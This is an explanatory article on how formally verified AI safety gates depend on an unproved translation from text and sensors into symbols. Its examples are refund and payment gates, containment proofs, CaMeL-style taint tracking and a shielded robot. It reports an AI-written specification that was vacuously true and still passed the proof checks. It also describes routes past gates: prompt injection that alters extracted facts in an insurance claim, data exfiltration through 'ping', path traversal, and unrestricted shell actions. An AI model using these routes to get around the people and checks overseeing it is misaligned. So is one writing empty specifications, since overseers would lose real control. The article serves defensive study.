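# The unverified translation step in formally verified AI safety systems

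## How a formal guarantee depends on turning inputs into symbols

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to compilers and operating-system kernels, and researchers and companies now propose it as a safety measure for artificial intelligence. The usual design puts a program that follows exact logical rules between an AI and the world. If the designers can prove that this program never lets a forbidden action through, the action will not happen even if the AI is unreliable or hostile.

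Logical rules operate on symbols, so a component called the *translation layer* must first turn text, images and events into symbols. The proof usually doesn't cover this layer, even though it is often a language model or a vision network, as fallible as the AI that the rules are meant to restrain.

In a *neurosymbolic system*, a neural network produces symbols and a logical program reasons over them. The use that matters most for safety is an explicit decision layer that checks an agent's proposed actions against formal rules and rejects or repairs the ones that fail. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe this layer in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* and add that its guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

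### A rule, a fact and a derivation

Suppose an airline lets an AI agent handle refund requests, and its rule is to refund a fare if and only if the airline cancelled the flight. Somebody first has to put the rule into a formal language. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that does this for company policies. The system uses a standard logic notation called SMT-LIB, in which `(=> airlineCancelled refundDue)` means "if the airline cancelled, a refund is due". Here `airlineCancelled` and `refundDue` are *predicates*, formal statements that are true or false of a given case.

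A *solver* is a program that mechanically derives what follows from formal rules and facts. Write M for the rules, P for the facts on record about one case and C for the conclusion under test. The solver reports that C is valid when

M ∧ P ⊨ C

which means that C is true in every possible situation where all of M and all of P are true. One way to establish this is to look for a counterexample, a situation that satisfies M and P but makes C false. If the solver can show that no counterexample exists, C follows. With the refund rule and no facts at all, a counterexample is easy to find (the flight ran and nobody is owed anything), so the solver does not report a refund as due. Add the fact `airlineCancelled` and the counterexamples are gone.

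A *gate* sits between the agent and the airline's money. It is a deterministic program that uses the formal rules to allow or block each action the agent requests. The gate's *specification* is the property the designers want to prove about it, written in a formal language. Here it could be "pay no refund unless `refundDue` follows from the rules and the recorded facts". A *formal guarantee* is a mathematical proof that the gate satisfies its specification, given stated assumptions.

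Suppose a customer's plane leaves an hour late, but the customer is stuck in traffic and misses it anyway. The customer writes, "my flight was a mess and I couldn't fly". The *extractor*, the component that turns each input into formal facts, reads the message and records `airlineCancelled`. The solver applies the rule and derives `refundDue`, and the gate issues the refund. The refund is wrong because the airline didn't cancel the flight, but every step after the extraction is correct, so an auditor who reran the derivation would get the same answer.

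Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) call the output of such a run a "confidently wrong certificate" in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. They point out that a solver's guarantee applies to the formula it received, never to the sentence a person wrote. They consider the certificate worse than having none because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. That seems right for the refund. A clerk who saw only "the model thinks this customer is owed money" might open the booking and check, but probably wouldn't after seeing a valid proof.

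A better solver would not have helped, because deduction carries truth from premises to conclusions but cannot establish the premises. Every proof about a working system therefore has the form "if these facts hold, then this follows". Descriptions of the best-known verified programs state these conditions explicitly. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, state its theorem as follows: if the compiler succeeds, and if the source program runs without undefined behaviour, then the output behaves as the source does. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its developers' page *What the Proofs Assume* says that "It is when assumptions connect to reality where things may still fail", and lists what the proof takes for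 granted, including working hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, and some 1,200 lines of start-up code.

The seL4 kernel's assumptions fit on a page, and engineers can review them once and then mostly leave them alone. With a refund gate, however, they must assume for each new message that the extractor interpreted it correctly.

### Rules go in once, facts go in every time

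*Rule translation* turns a written policy into formal rules, usually once and in advance. *Fact translation* turns each input into formal facts while the system runs. Either translation is *faithful* if its output has the same meaning as the original. In the AWS system, one component drafts the rules offline, where specialists can inspect, test and repair them, and another translates each question and answer as it arrives.

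Translating a policy into formal rules can introduce the same mistakes a person makes when reading quickly. Bayless and colleagues studied the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, which states early on that a passenger who didn't travel on a flight that operated gets no refund, and lists exceptions much further down. The automatic translation turned the early sentence into a rule without exceptions. When the researchers tested the case of a passenger who had been denied boarding by the airline, the solver found that one rule granted the refund and another ruled it out, so it flagged the case as impossible. The error was detectable because it produced a contradiction. If the translation had dropped the denied-boarding exception, the rules would have been consistent and the passenger would have been refused a refund.

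This would have been a *false refusal*, a translation error that makes an allowed action look forbidden. Safety arguments are mostly about *false permits*, which make forbidden actions look allowed, as happened with the payment to the customer in the traffic jam.

Repairing the Ryanair rules took several person-hours, which is reasonable for a document that the airline will use thousands of times, but nobody can do that much work for each customer message. The product manual, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, divides every check into a "translate" step, which uses language models instead and may contain errors, and a "validate" step, which is mathematically sound if the translation is correct. According to the manual, the plain-English description attached to each variable affects translation accuracy more than any other factor. If a variable counts months of employment and its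 description omits that "2 years" means 24, the system may not assign it a value.

Some facts have no matching symbol. The AWS manual gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for the note being fake, the solver may find the claim valid. The system will probably list the fakery among the phrases it could not translate, and the manual advises treating that list as a warning. Similarly, if the refund extractor's vocabulary contains `airlineCancelled` but nothing for "customer missed the flight", it may translate a vague complaint as `airlineCancelled` because no other symbol is close.

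Checking the form of the output catches few of these mistakes. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system in which a neural translator turns English requirements into a logic of events over time, and an automatic checker examines the result. The checker can reject a formula that is impossible to satisfy or trivially true, but it cannot establish that a sensible-looking formula is what the writer meant. *CPUNeSy* (2026) also distinguishes validating an inference from checking its premises, and notes that a well-formed formula may still assert something unsupported. The extractor's entry `airlineCancelled` is false, even though it is well formed, possible and non-trivial.

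Correct decisions also do not prove that the symbols are right. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same action, its network can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. The mistake becomes apparent only when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people.

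An airline could look the flight up in its own records instead of relying on the customer's prose. This is an improvement, but it only moves the translation layer. The database entry now represents events at the airport as symbols, so the guarantee depends on the person or system that wrote it.

### From an approved symbol back to the world

A system that acts must also turn symbols back into actions. Designers often restrict an agent to *typed actions*, which are requests in a fixed form, such as a payment with a recipient and an amount, so that the gate has a definite request to check. Other software then carries out the approved action. When the gate approves the symbols `refund(booking, amount)`, the customer receives the right refund only if the payment system reads the amount in the right currency and pays it once.

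Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked out the logic of both crossings on a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo's requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer has no way to observe an entry. It receives signals when somebody inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock. So the requirement R has to follow from two things together, the specification S of what the computer does and a set of facts E about the environment:

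E, S ⊢ R

One such fact is that nobody can push a locked barrier. Another is that hydraulic damping leaves at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next, so the computer has that long to lock the barrier behind a visitor. If the damping wears out, the computer can follow its specification fully while people enter without paying. The predicates rely on what Jackson and Zave call designations, careful informal descriptions such as "in event e a valid coin is inserted into the coin slot". Designations state what each symbol refers to in the world, and because they are informal, no proof can check them.

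A *world model* is a formal description of how actions affect the environment. A cautious designer makes it a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it may include outcomes that can't happen but omits none that can. Possible outcomes are easy to miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, describes how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains but let `ping` run without it. The command tests whether another computer responds, after first looking up that computer's name in the internet's address directory. A malicious instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent put secret keys into the lookup. The approved symbol represented only a harmless test, although the real action could also send out data.

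### What has to work without a proof

The *trusted base* is everything outside a proof that must be correct for the proof to mean anything. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), a paper on verified low-level software, says that every proof about a real-world artefact has a trusted base, because no such proof is fully self-contained. *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for verifying cryptographic proof systems, includes the theorem statement in the trusted base, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a misstated theorem.

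For the refund gate, then, the trusted base contains the formal rule, the variable descriptions, the extractor, the payment system, the hardware, and any unverified parts of the solver and gate. If a language model supplies the facts on which the gate decides, that model is also part of the trusted base, even though it is neither small nor verified. This undermines the design's appeal, which was that the AI could stay outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and keeping the trusted base small, but it also says that any tool component that enforcement requires belongs inside the base.

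### How many wrong approvals get through

It is possible to put a number on this dependence. For a single message, let W be the event that the system approves an action the written rule forbids. Let F be the event of a false permit, and let O be an error anywhere else, in the solver, the gate's code, the hardware or the payment system. If neither F nor O occurs, the symbols do not make a forbidden action look allowed and everything downstream works, so the approval is right. Every wrongful approval therefore involves F or O or both, and

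P(W) ≤ P(F) + P(O)

The chance of a wrongful approval is at most P(F), the chance of a false permit, plus P(O), the chance of an error elsewhere. This bound holds whether or not the two kinds of error are independent. Proofs about the solver and the gate reduce P(O) but do not change P(F).

Suppose, for illustration, that the airline receives 10,000 messages a day, the extractor gets 1% of them wrong, and a fifth of those errors are false permits. That makes 100 extraction errors a day, of which 20 are false permits and the other 80 are false refusals or change nothing. Even with a flawless solver and flawless code, where P(O) is zero, the system approves 20 wrong refunds a day, about 7,300 a year. If the solver and the code had previously failed once in a million messages, making them perfect would prevent one wrong decision every hundred days.

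Twenty wrong refunds a day are a larger share of the refunds paid than of all requests. Bayless and colleagues define soundness as 1 − p, where p is the probability, over all requests, that the system wrongly declares a claim valid, and they aim for at least 99%. The imaginary airline wrongly approves 20 of its 10,000 daily requests, so its soundness is 99.8%. At that volume, the target would allow up to 100 wrong refunds a day. But if the airline pays 400 refunds a day, 5% of them are wrong.

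The arithmetic also assumes that errors are scattered among ordinary messages, but a mistake in translating a rule affects every case the rule wrongly covers. If the formal rule grants a refund to everyone who didn't travel, the system will pay every customer who overslept until somebody notices. Customers who discover which wording triggers a payment would also raise the error rate.

### Other failures that end in a wrong refund

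A wrong payment can come from a bad rule applied correctly rather than from a translation error, and the repair depends on the cause. A 2024 US regulation, for example, defines a cancelled flight by its flight number. A flight is cancelled if it was in the carrier's reservation system under that number when the customer bought the ticket and the carrier did not operate it. If the airline renumbers a flight but flies it at the same hour between the same cities, an extractor would be right to record the original flight as cancelled, and the passenger is eligible for a refund.

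The preamble to the regulation spelled out this consequence, so it was not a drafting error. Airlines objected that a new flight number has no material effect on passengers. Alaska and Hawaiian had tens of thousands of flights to renumber after their merger, and the U.S. Department of Transportation accepted that this harmed no one. According to its *Airline Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2025), the department then stopped enforcing the rule for renumbered flights that run without significant change or delay. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* gives July 7, 2027 as the current end of that pause, while the department works on a new definition. Because the rule as written required the unwanted refunds, more accurate extraction would only have produced them more reliably.

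Formal verification is strongest against a different kind of error, a bug in the code. For example, the extractor correctly records that the flight operated and the solver finds no refund due, but the payment program reads the wrong field and pays one anyway. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 kernel, lists classes of programming error, including buffer overflows, that the kernel's proof excludes if its assumptions hold.

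If a bug makes the proof checker accept an invalid proof, the guarantee never existed. The seL4 developers think this is unlikely for their own proof, because little of their checker's code has to be correct and a separate small program can recheck the proof. They tell concerned readers to worry about the proof's assumptions instead. Similarly, according to the AWS manual, if the rules are certainly correct and a test still returns an unexpected result, the fault is most likely in the translation.

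A translation error cannot always be distinguished from a bad rule. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund when departure is delayed by at least five hours, but does not specify whether passengers who waited and took the flight can claim it. A formal rule must either include or exclude these passengers. Neither version is faithful or unfaithful until someone with authority over the policy decides what it means. Bayless and colleagues conclude that no language model can make that decision for the airline.

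## What a containment proof covers and what it takes on trust

The refund gate depends on its extractor because its rule mentions the cancellation, a fact that only the extractor supplies. A designer can remove that dependence by writing rules that refer only to the requested action and the gate's own records, such as "Never read a file outside this folder." The gate can apply this rule to any request without knowing why the AI made it, so a proof about the gate need not assume anything about the AI.

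*Containment Verification* turns this idea into a general method, which Moon and Varshney developed in 2026. The method verifies the *agentic framework*, the software that receives an AI's requests and carries them out. Moon and Varshney's test case is PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. Each part of a PocketFlow agent emits a label, and the main loop uses the label to choose which part runs next. They proved that this loop reads files only under a configured folder, calls only listed tools and stops after a set number of steps.

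### An AI that may request anything

The researchers model the AI as an *oracle* that, at each step, can return any typed action the framework accepts. They call this "havoc" semantics, after a technique in program verification that gives a variable an arbitrary value so that a proof has to work for every possible value. The oracle may request a sensible file, a forbidden file, or the same forbidden file a thousand times.

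The result therefore does not depend on the AI's abilities or aims. A hostile superintelligence would choose its actions more cleverly than a small language model, but it would choose them from the same set A, and the proof covers every sequence of those actions. Moon contrasts this with red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) and interpretability research, whose conclusions depend on how a particular model behaves or works internally.

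### From a simple model to the framework's code

The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model, M, is a short specification of how the framework should respond to each action. The operational model, I, follows the framework's actual loop. In either model, a step starts in a state s, receives an action a, produces a *boundary event* e and ends in a state s′. A boundary event is either something with an effect outside the framework, such as a file read, or a record that the framework rejected the request. A policy Π is true or false of each step.

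The researchers first prove that M is safe, meaning that every step satisfies its policy Π_M whatever actions arrive. They do this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, by showing that the starting state is safe and that no action can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

*Boundary-event refinement* then ties I to M through three conditions:

- Every starting state of I corresponds to a starting state of M.
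- Whenever I takes a step on an action a from a state that corresponds to one of M's, M can take a step on the same action, and the new states and the events correspond too.
- If M's step satisfies Π_M, the corresponding step of I satisfies I's own policy, Π_I.

The soundness theorem concludes that for every oracle, every run of I and every step i,

Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

For any run of I, whatever actions the AI chose, the first condition gives M a matching starting state, and the second lets M follow the run step by step with the same actions. M is safe for every sequence of actions, so it is safe for this one, and the third condition then implies that I is safe in this run too.

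Suppose the permitted folder is `/work`, and the AI requests `/work/notes.txt` and then `/etc/passwd`. Both models read the first file and reject the second request. If a bug in the loop let the second read through, M would have no matching step, because M never reads outside the folder. Dafny would then reject the proof. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the loop for the two agents the researchers tried.

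The theorem is still about symbols, in this case the text of file paths. For file reads, Dafny checks that each recorded path starts with the path of the permitted folder. The path `/work/../secrets` passes this check if the permitted folder is `/work`, even though it leads out of that folder. Unless other code resolves such paths before the check, a read can satisfy the formal rule and still break the rule the designer intended.

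### The trusted base and the parser's place in it

For the deployed system, the trusted base contains:

- the policy Π_I, which has to express what the designers want;
- the correspondences between the states and events of the two models;
- the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop;
- the code that turns the AI's raw output into typed actions;
- Dafny's verifier and its compiler, which turns the verified program into Python.

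This list does not include the AI, its training or its prompts. The operational model also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults, so the proof does not cover their effects on the running Python program. The researchers tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

The translation layer is the fourth item. A parser reads the model's output, and a small piece of connecting code passes the result to the verified loop. The researchers trust this code only to supply members of A. If the model writes "480" and the parser produces 4800, the result is still a well-typed action, so the loop will apply the policy correctly to 4800 and the theorem still holds. A value of the wrong type, such as text where the loop expects a number, could undermine the theorem, because the proof covers only members of A.

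Containment verification avoids the problem of the refund gate, but only for some properties. The proved property holds however badly the AI or the parser misreads the world, because it does not refer to the parts of the world that they read. The researchers acknowledge that properties such as truthfulness are out of scope, since checking them would require interpreting the AI's output.

### An allowed recipient and the wrong amount

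A company might use an agent to pay its invoices. The agent can request one typed action, `pay(recipient, amount)`, and a verified gate allows payments only to approved suppliers, up to €5,000 at a time. An approved supplier, Northgate Paper, sends an invoice for €480 that also mentions the €4,800 worth of paper the company has bought this year. The agent takes the wrong figure and requests `pay(Northgate, 4800)`.

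The recipient is on the list and the amount is under the limit, so the gate pays. The proof is correct, and the company has overpaid by €4,320. Other policies would have handled the same request differently:

| Policy | Effect on the €4,800 request |
|---|---|
| The recipient must be an approved supplier | Allows it |
| No payment may exceed €5,000 | Allows it. A limit of €1,000 would block it, along with every genuine invoice above €1,000 |
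| No invoice may be paid twice | Allows it, because this is the first payment |
| The amount must match an order that a buyer entered earlier | Blocks it, because the order is for €480 |
| The amount must not come from an outside document | Blocks it, but would also block the correct €480 |
| Pay only what the company owes | The gate cannot apply this without a recorded fact about the debt |

The researchers list three ways in which a deployed system could fail: the refinement proof fails, some effect bypasses the verified loop, or the formal policy does not capture the intended one. The overpayment is the third kind of failure if the company intended "pay only what we owe". A better-written formula would not be enough to fix it, because the gate would need a predicate such as `amountOwed`, and somebody or something would have to supply its value. If a language model supplies it by reading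 the invoice, the trusted base again includes the extractor. Gates compiled from written company policies often have this problem because those policies contain many conditions about what happened.

The purchase order works because a person recorded the same debt earlier, without using the invoice. Accountants relied on such independent records long before language models. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) collects the conclusions of security specialists who examined David Clark and David Wilson's model of data integrity. In that model, different people request goods, issue the order, receive the delivery and authorise the payment. The model also separates checking that records agree with each other from checking that they match the physical goods. A stock system can confirm that its own figures balance, but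 somebody still has to count what is in the storeroom.

Participants in the same workshop thought that having two people do exactly the same thing, such as typing in the same form, was a weaker check than having them reach the result by different processes. By that standard, asking a second language model to read the Northgate invoice is a weak check, because both models would see the misleading figure. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order would be a stronger check, because the purchase order does not contain that figure.

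*APEX* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions just before they execute, gives an example in which a payment's recipient is better protected than its amount. A user asks an agent to adjust the rent according to a landlord's notice, which announces an increase of €100. An attacker has added an instruction to send the money to another account, and the agent proposes paying €1,200 to the attacker. The system compares the recipient with the one in the existing standing payment and restores the original. The old payment doesn't contain the new amount, so the system has the agent read the increase from the notice, then checks that the old rent plus the increase equals €1,200. This check would also pass if the notice gave a false increase, or if the agent misread the increase and proposed the matching total.

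### A safety rule with nothing to check

Somebody has to write the policy, the two models and the correspondences between them. Moon and Varshney gave most of this work to language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code of each agent, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the Dafny specifications. A specification can be provable because it demands nothing, so each one had to pass three quality checks before the final proof attempt:

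- Dafny had to accept its syntax and types within thirty seconds.
- When the pipeline stripped the proof of its substance, Dafny had to reject what was left. If it still accepted the result, the specification required too little.
- When a language model inserted a plausible mistake into the proof, Dafny had to reject that as well.

One of the two test agents retrieved documents and was allowed to read only those on a list called `allowed_docs`. The researchers' template for safety rules had no field for documents. It had fields for tools, `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`, and a rule connecting them:

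for every j with 0 ≤ j < |tool_calls|, tool_calls[j] ∈ allowed_tools

The researchers ran the pipeline in two ways. In one, the model that wrote the safety property was not given the agent's code, and it used `tool_calls` to stand for the documents read. In the other, the model was given the code. It detected that the template did not fit and wrote a specification in which `tool_calls` never changed. The list stayed empty in every run, so no j could break the rule, which made it *vacuously true*. This specification passed all three checks and Dafny proved it, although it did not restrict which documents the agent read.

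The checks missed the problem because they test the main body of the proof but not whether each safety rule ever applies to any case. The researchers propose adding a check for this. The empty rule appeared only in the comparison runs that revealed the code, which their normal procedure hides. With two agents and four runs in total, the experiment cannot show how common such failures are.

The theorem in the version that passed legitimately is also misleading, because its symbol `tool_calls` refers to documents read. A reviewer who trusts the name will believe that the system restricts the agent's tools. Jackson and Zave's designations, informal descriptions that specify what each symbol refers to, are meant to prevent this mistake. The proposed check for empty rules would not detect a misleading name.

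### Why a shell command empties the guarantee

A typed action restricts an AI only as much as its type does. Suppose a designer adds `run_shell(command)`, which passes a line of text to the computer's command interpreter. The action has a fixed form, and the policy can list it as an allowed tool. The AI can then delete the company's records, copy its files to a stranger's server or pay Northgate through the bank's website, and the framework will record each as a call to an allowed tool. The theorem is still true, but it no longer rules out anything the company fears.

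The rule about files also fails. When a shell command opens `/etc/passwd`, the framework records a tool call but no file read, so the proof doesn't cover that read. A policy about the text of the command would need a reliable account of what every command does, which Claude Code lacked when it let `ping` run without approval.

Mouse clicks raise the same difficulty. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. They point out that an action such as `send_email(to, subject, body)` has a clear meaning, but `click(x, y)` might log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is at those coordinates. A policy based only on x and y can't distinguish these actions. Something has to interpret the screen first, and the guarantee then depends on that interpretation.

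Moon and Varshney conclude that a containment proof gets its strength from the narrow set of actions a framework exposes. PocketFlow, as they verified it, has only four kinds of action. They describe larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds, as the next test of the method. They also advise pairing the proof with a sandbox, which confines a program at the operating-system level.

### CaMeL and the origin of a value

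CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, records where each value came from, which a policy about actions alone does not do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A *privileged* language model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan as a short program. This model never sees emails, web pages or other outside text. When the plan needs something from such text, it calls a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return a value. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

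One of their examples is a plan that reads the messages in a channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends Bob "Meeting at 3pm". An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the plan or change the wording of the message, but may be able to make the quarantined model return a different address. Nikolaou and colleagues write that an injected instruction "can only alter the value bound to a variable".

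That is a large improvement over an agent that obeys whatever it reads, but for a payment the value may be all that matters. Foerster and colleagues distinguish the two properties. Keeping planning apart from reading guarantees *control flow integrity*, which means that only the planner decides which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. It does not guarantee *data flow security*, because hostile text can still influence the arguments of those functions and the values the plan branches on.

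CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to close this gap, but they do not distinguish the correct invoice amount from the false one. One rule that Nikolaou and colleagues formalise forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount is *tainted*, meaning that it derives from an untrusted source. This rule stops the agent from paying Northgate €4,800, but it also blocks the correct payment of €480, because both figures come from the same document and carry the same tag. A company that wants its agent to pay invoices without asking has to relax the rule for amounts, and the policy then allows either payment.

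*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such designs and includes a similar case. A quarantined model extracts a sender's address from an untrusted email that also contains an attack. The agent sends the right message to the right person, and the address keeps its untrusted label throughout. That label would also have been correct if the model had extracted the attacker's address.

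*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions whose core has proofs in Lean, a proof checker. In the main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once, at the address that a designated directory returns. The verified core checks the address, the origin of the text and the number of attempts. If the directory has been tampered with, the core will follow its rule correctly and approve sending the report to the wrong address. The paper states that the proofs assume the correctness of the Python layer that translates policies and calls for the core, and that a value's trust flag "does not prove that the content is correct".

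They also found a gap in the rule about the text's origin. The rule required the text to come from `Sanitize`, the function that selects the public fields, but an agent could satisfy it by running `Sanitize` on an attacker's document and sending the result. A further rule fixed this by requiring that the input to `Sanitize` be the report itself. The fix was possible because the system records the history of its data, but that history doesn't show whether Alice's entry in the directory is right.

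### A robot that follows its rules on a misread floor

Physical machines have a translation layer on each side of the rules. Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, a paper from the 2026 conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning, put a formally constructed filter, or *shield*, between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a spoken-style command such as "Trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits, which encode the gait, the speed, the direction and a few other choices. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the type of terrain, the slope and the distance to obstacles. One of the rules is

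always (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

The researchers compute the shield in advance from all the rules together, so that it has a safe response to any sequence of commands and surroundings the specification covers. At each step, the shield passes the command on if the rules allow it and otherwise replaces it with one they allow.

A mistranslated command can't make the robot break the rules. The language model may turn "Show us how nervous you are" into a gallop, but the shield will slow the robot down on slippery ground. Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps on each of four simulated robots. Commands from a human operator led to 495 safety violations without the shield and none with it. When a language model planned the robot's movements without feedback on its mistakes, there were 560 violations without the shield and none with it. The shield took about a tenth of a millisecond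 per step.

A mistranslated command can still send the robot somewhere the operator didn't intend. If the operator says left but the model sets the bit for turning right, and no rule forbids a right turn, the robot turns right.

An error about the surroundings is more serious, because the rules treat the symbols describing the surroundings as facts. Suppose a camera system classifies a wet tiled floor as flat and dry. The shield then doesn't apply the rule about slippery terrain, and lets the robot run at full speed. The shield is built to handle the worst sequence of terrain readings, including a sudden change from flat to slippery, but it assumes that each reading is true. In the experiments, the simulator supplied the readings directly, so the robot could not misperceive the floor. The zeros therefore confirm that the shield enforces its rules, but they don't measure how often a real robot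 would apply them to the wrong terrain. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise and errors in converting measurements to symbols among the problems they still have to solve for physical hardware.

### The claim of immunity to prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) claims "inherent immunity to prompt injection attacks" for a system that decides insurance claims. A language model first translates the insurer's terms and conditions into logical rules, which experts can correct. When a customer submits a claim, another language model, the extractor, reads the customer's text and lists the people, objects and relations in it as formal facts. A solver then tries to prove from the rules and facts that the insurance covers the claim.

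They argue that the final decision comes from the solver, which reads no natural language. The extractor can only fill in predicates from a fixed list, and the solver can only answer yes or no. They write that an attacker who manipulated the extractor could "at worst" alter the facts, and could not add rules or change the reasoning.

All of that may be true, and yet altering the facts is enough to get paid. Suppose a travel policy covers cancellation when a relative falls ill, and its definition of a relative excludes cousins. Alice's cousin Tom is ill. Alice writes this in the claim and adds a sentence instructing any software that reads it to record Tom as a relative. If the extractor complies, it produces

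is_sick(TOM) ∧ is_relative(TOM, ALICE)

and the solver proves `is_covered(ALICE)`. The attack introduced no rule and left the reasoning intact. The restriction to yes or no does not help the insurer either, because yes is the answer that Alice wanted.

Alice could also lie and call Tom a brother. No reader could detect the lie from the claim's text, but the insurer would at least have a false statement in writing. With the injection, the claim correctly describes Tom as a cousin while the formal facts contradict it. Because the person who writes the input also profits from a false permit, altered facts are hard to dismiss here as a limited attack surface.

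Peer and Stabinger base their claim of immunity on the system's design and report no experiments with attacks. The design does provide *containment* in Moon and Varshney's sense, meaning that hostile text cannot make the system run a command or rewrite the policy. It also lets an insurer send a case to a human whenever the proof relies on a predicate the insurer has chosen, such as one for serious injury. An insurer that chose `is_relative` would have a person look at Alice's claim before paying it.

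The solver's deductions were valid throughout the researchers' tests, but accuracy still depended on the extractor, even when nobody attacked it. The system decided 72.94% of travel claims correctly with automatically translated rules and 87.17% after the researchers corrected the rules by hand. With the corrected rules but a smaller language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accuracy fell to 76.19%.

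## The argument that proofs about symbols do not reach the world

Containment verification proves facts about a program's requests and records. More ambitious proposals aim to prove facts about what happens outside the computer, for example that a laboratory machine never makes a dangerous virus. Such a proof must include a formal description of the machine, the virus and the people it might infect, and critics object that the proof then holds only for the description. Computer scientists and philosophers raised the same objection to program proofs in the 1980s, and software engineers stated it precisely in the 1990s.

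### Two proposals for proofs about outcomes

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes controlling advanced AI by building proof checkers into the machines it would need. Special hardware would run only *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it satisfies a specification. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would contain similar checkers and act only after verifying that an action meets their formal rules. An AI could write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

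In "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI", Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro conclude that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". One of their examples is a terrorist group that has an AI design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, every machine involved would require a proof of safety, and the design AI would produce only molecules "provably safe for humans". The proof for the molecules would have to cover human biology as well as software.

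Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But the axioms may allow a violation that is impossible in the real system. Jackson and Zave's zoo turnstile works because a hydraulic damper gives the computer time to lock the barrier. If the axioms omit the damper, the zoo's requirement cannot be proved, although the real turnstile still works. Adding the damper to the axioms makes the requirement provable, but the proof remains valid after the real damper has worn out.

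*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes the dependence on a model in its definition of a Guaranteed Safe AI system. Such a system combines an AI with a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's seventeen authors.

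In their formal definition, the world model m takes a state of the world x and an action a, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes next and what state the world enters. Each distribution gives definite odds. Where the designers don't know the odds, they put several distributions in the set, and the verifier has to consider all of them. Suppose it proves that the probability of harm is at most δ whichever distributions apply. Write f(x, a) for the distribution that describes what really happens. If

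f(x, a) ∈ m(x, a) for every x and a that can arise,

then the real probability of harm is also at most δ. This condition is what makes m a sound over-approximation. If f falls outside m even once, the proof is still valid mathematically, but the real risk may be higher than δ.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. Their scale for world models starts with no model and rises through opaque simulators, models audited by experts, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. The top level needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. A middle level of the scale for specifications uses logic for the overall rule and neural networks to connect human concepts with physical states. Those networks are extractors, so they are part of the trusted base of any system built this way.

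### The model between the computer and the world

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith presented *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to a congress of physicians working to prevent nuclear war. The paper begins with an American early-warning station that reported a Soviet missile attack because its radar had detected the rising moon. Smith argues that proving the software correct would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers had not thought of the moon and so would not have included it in the specification either.

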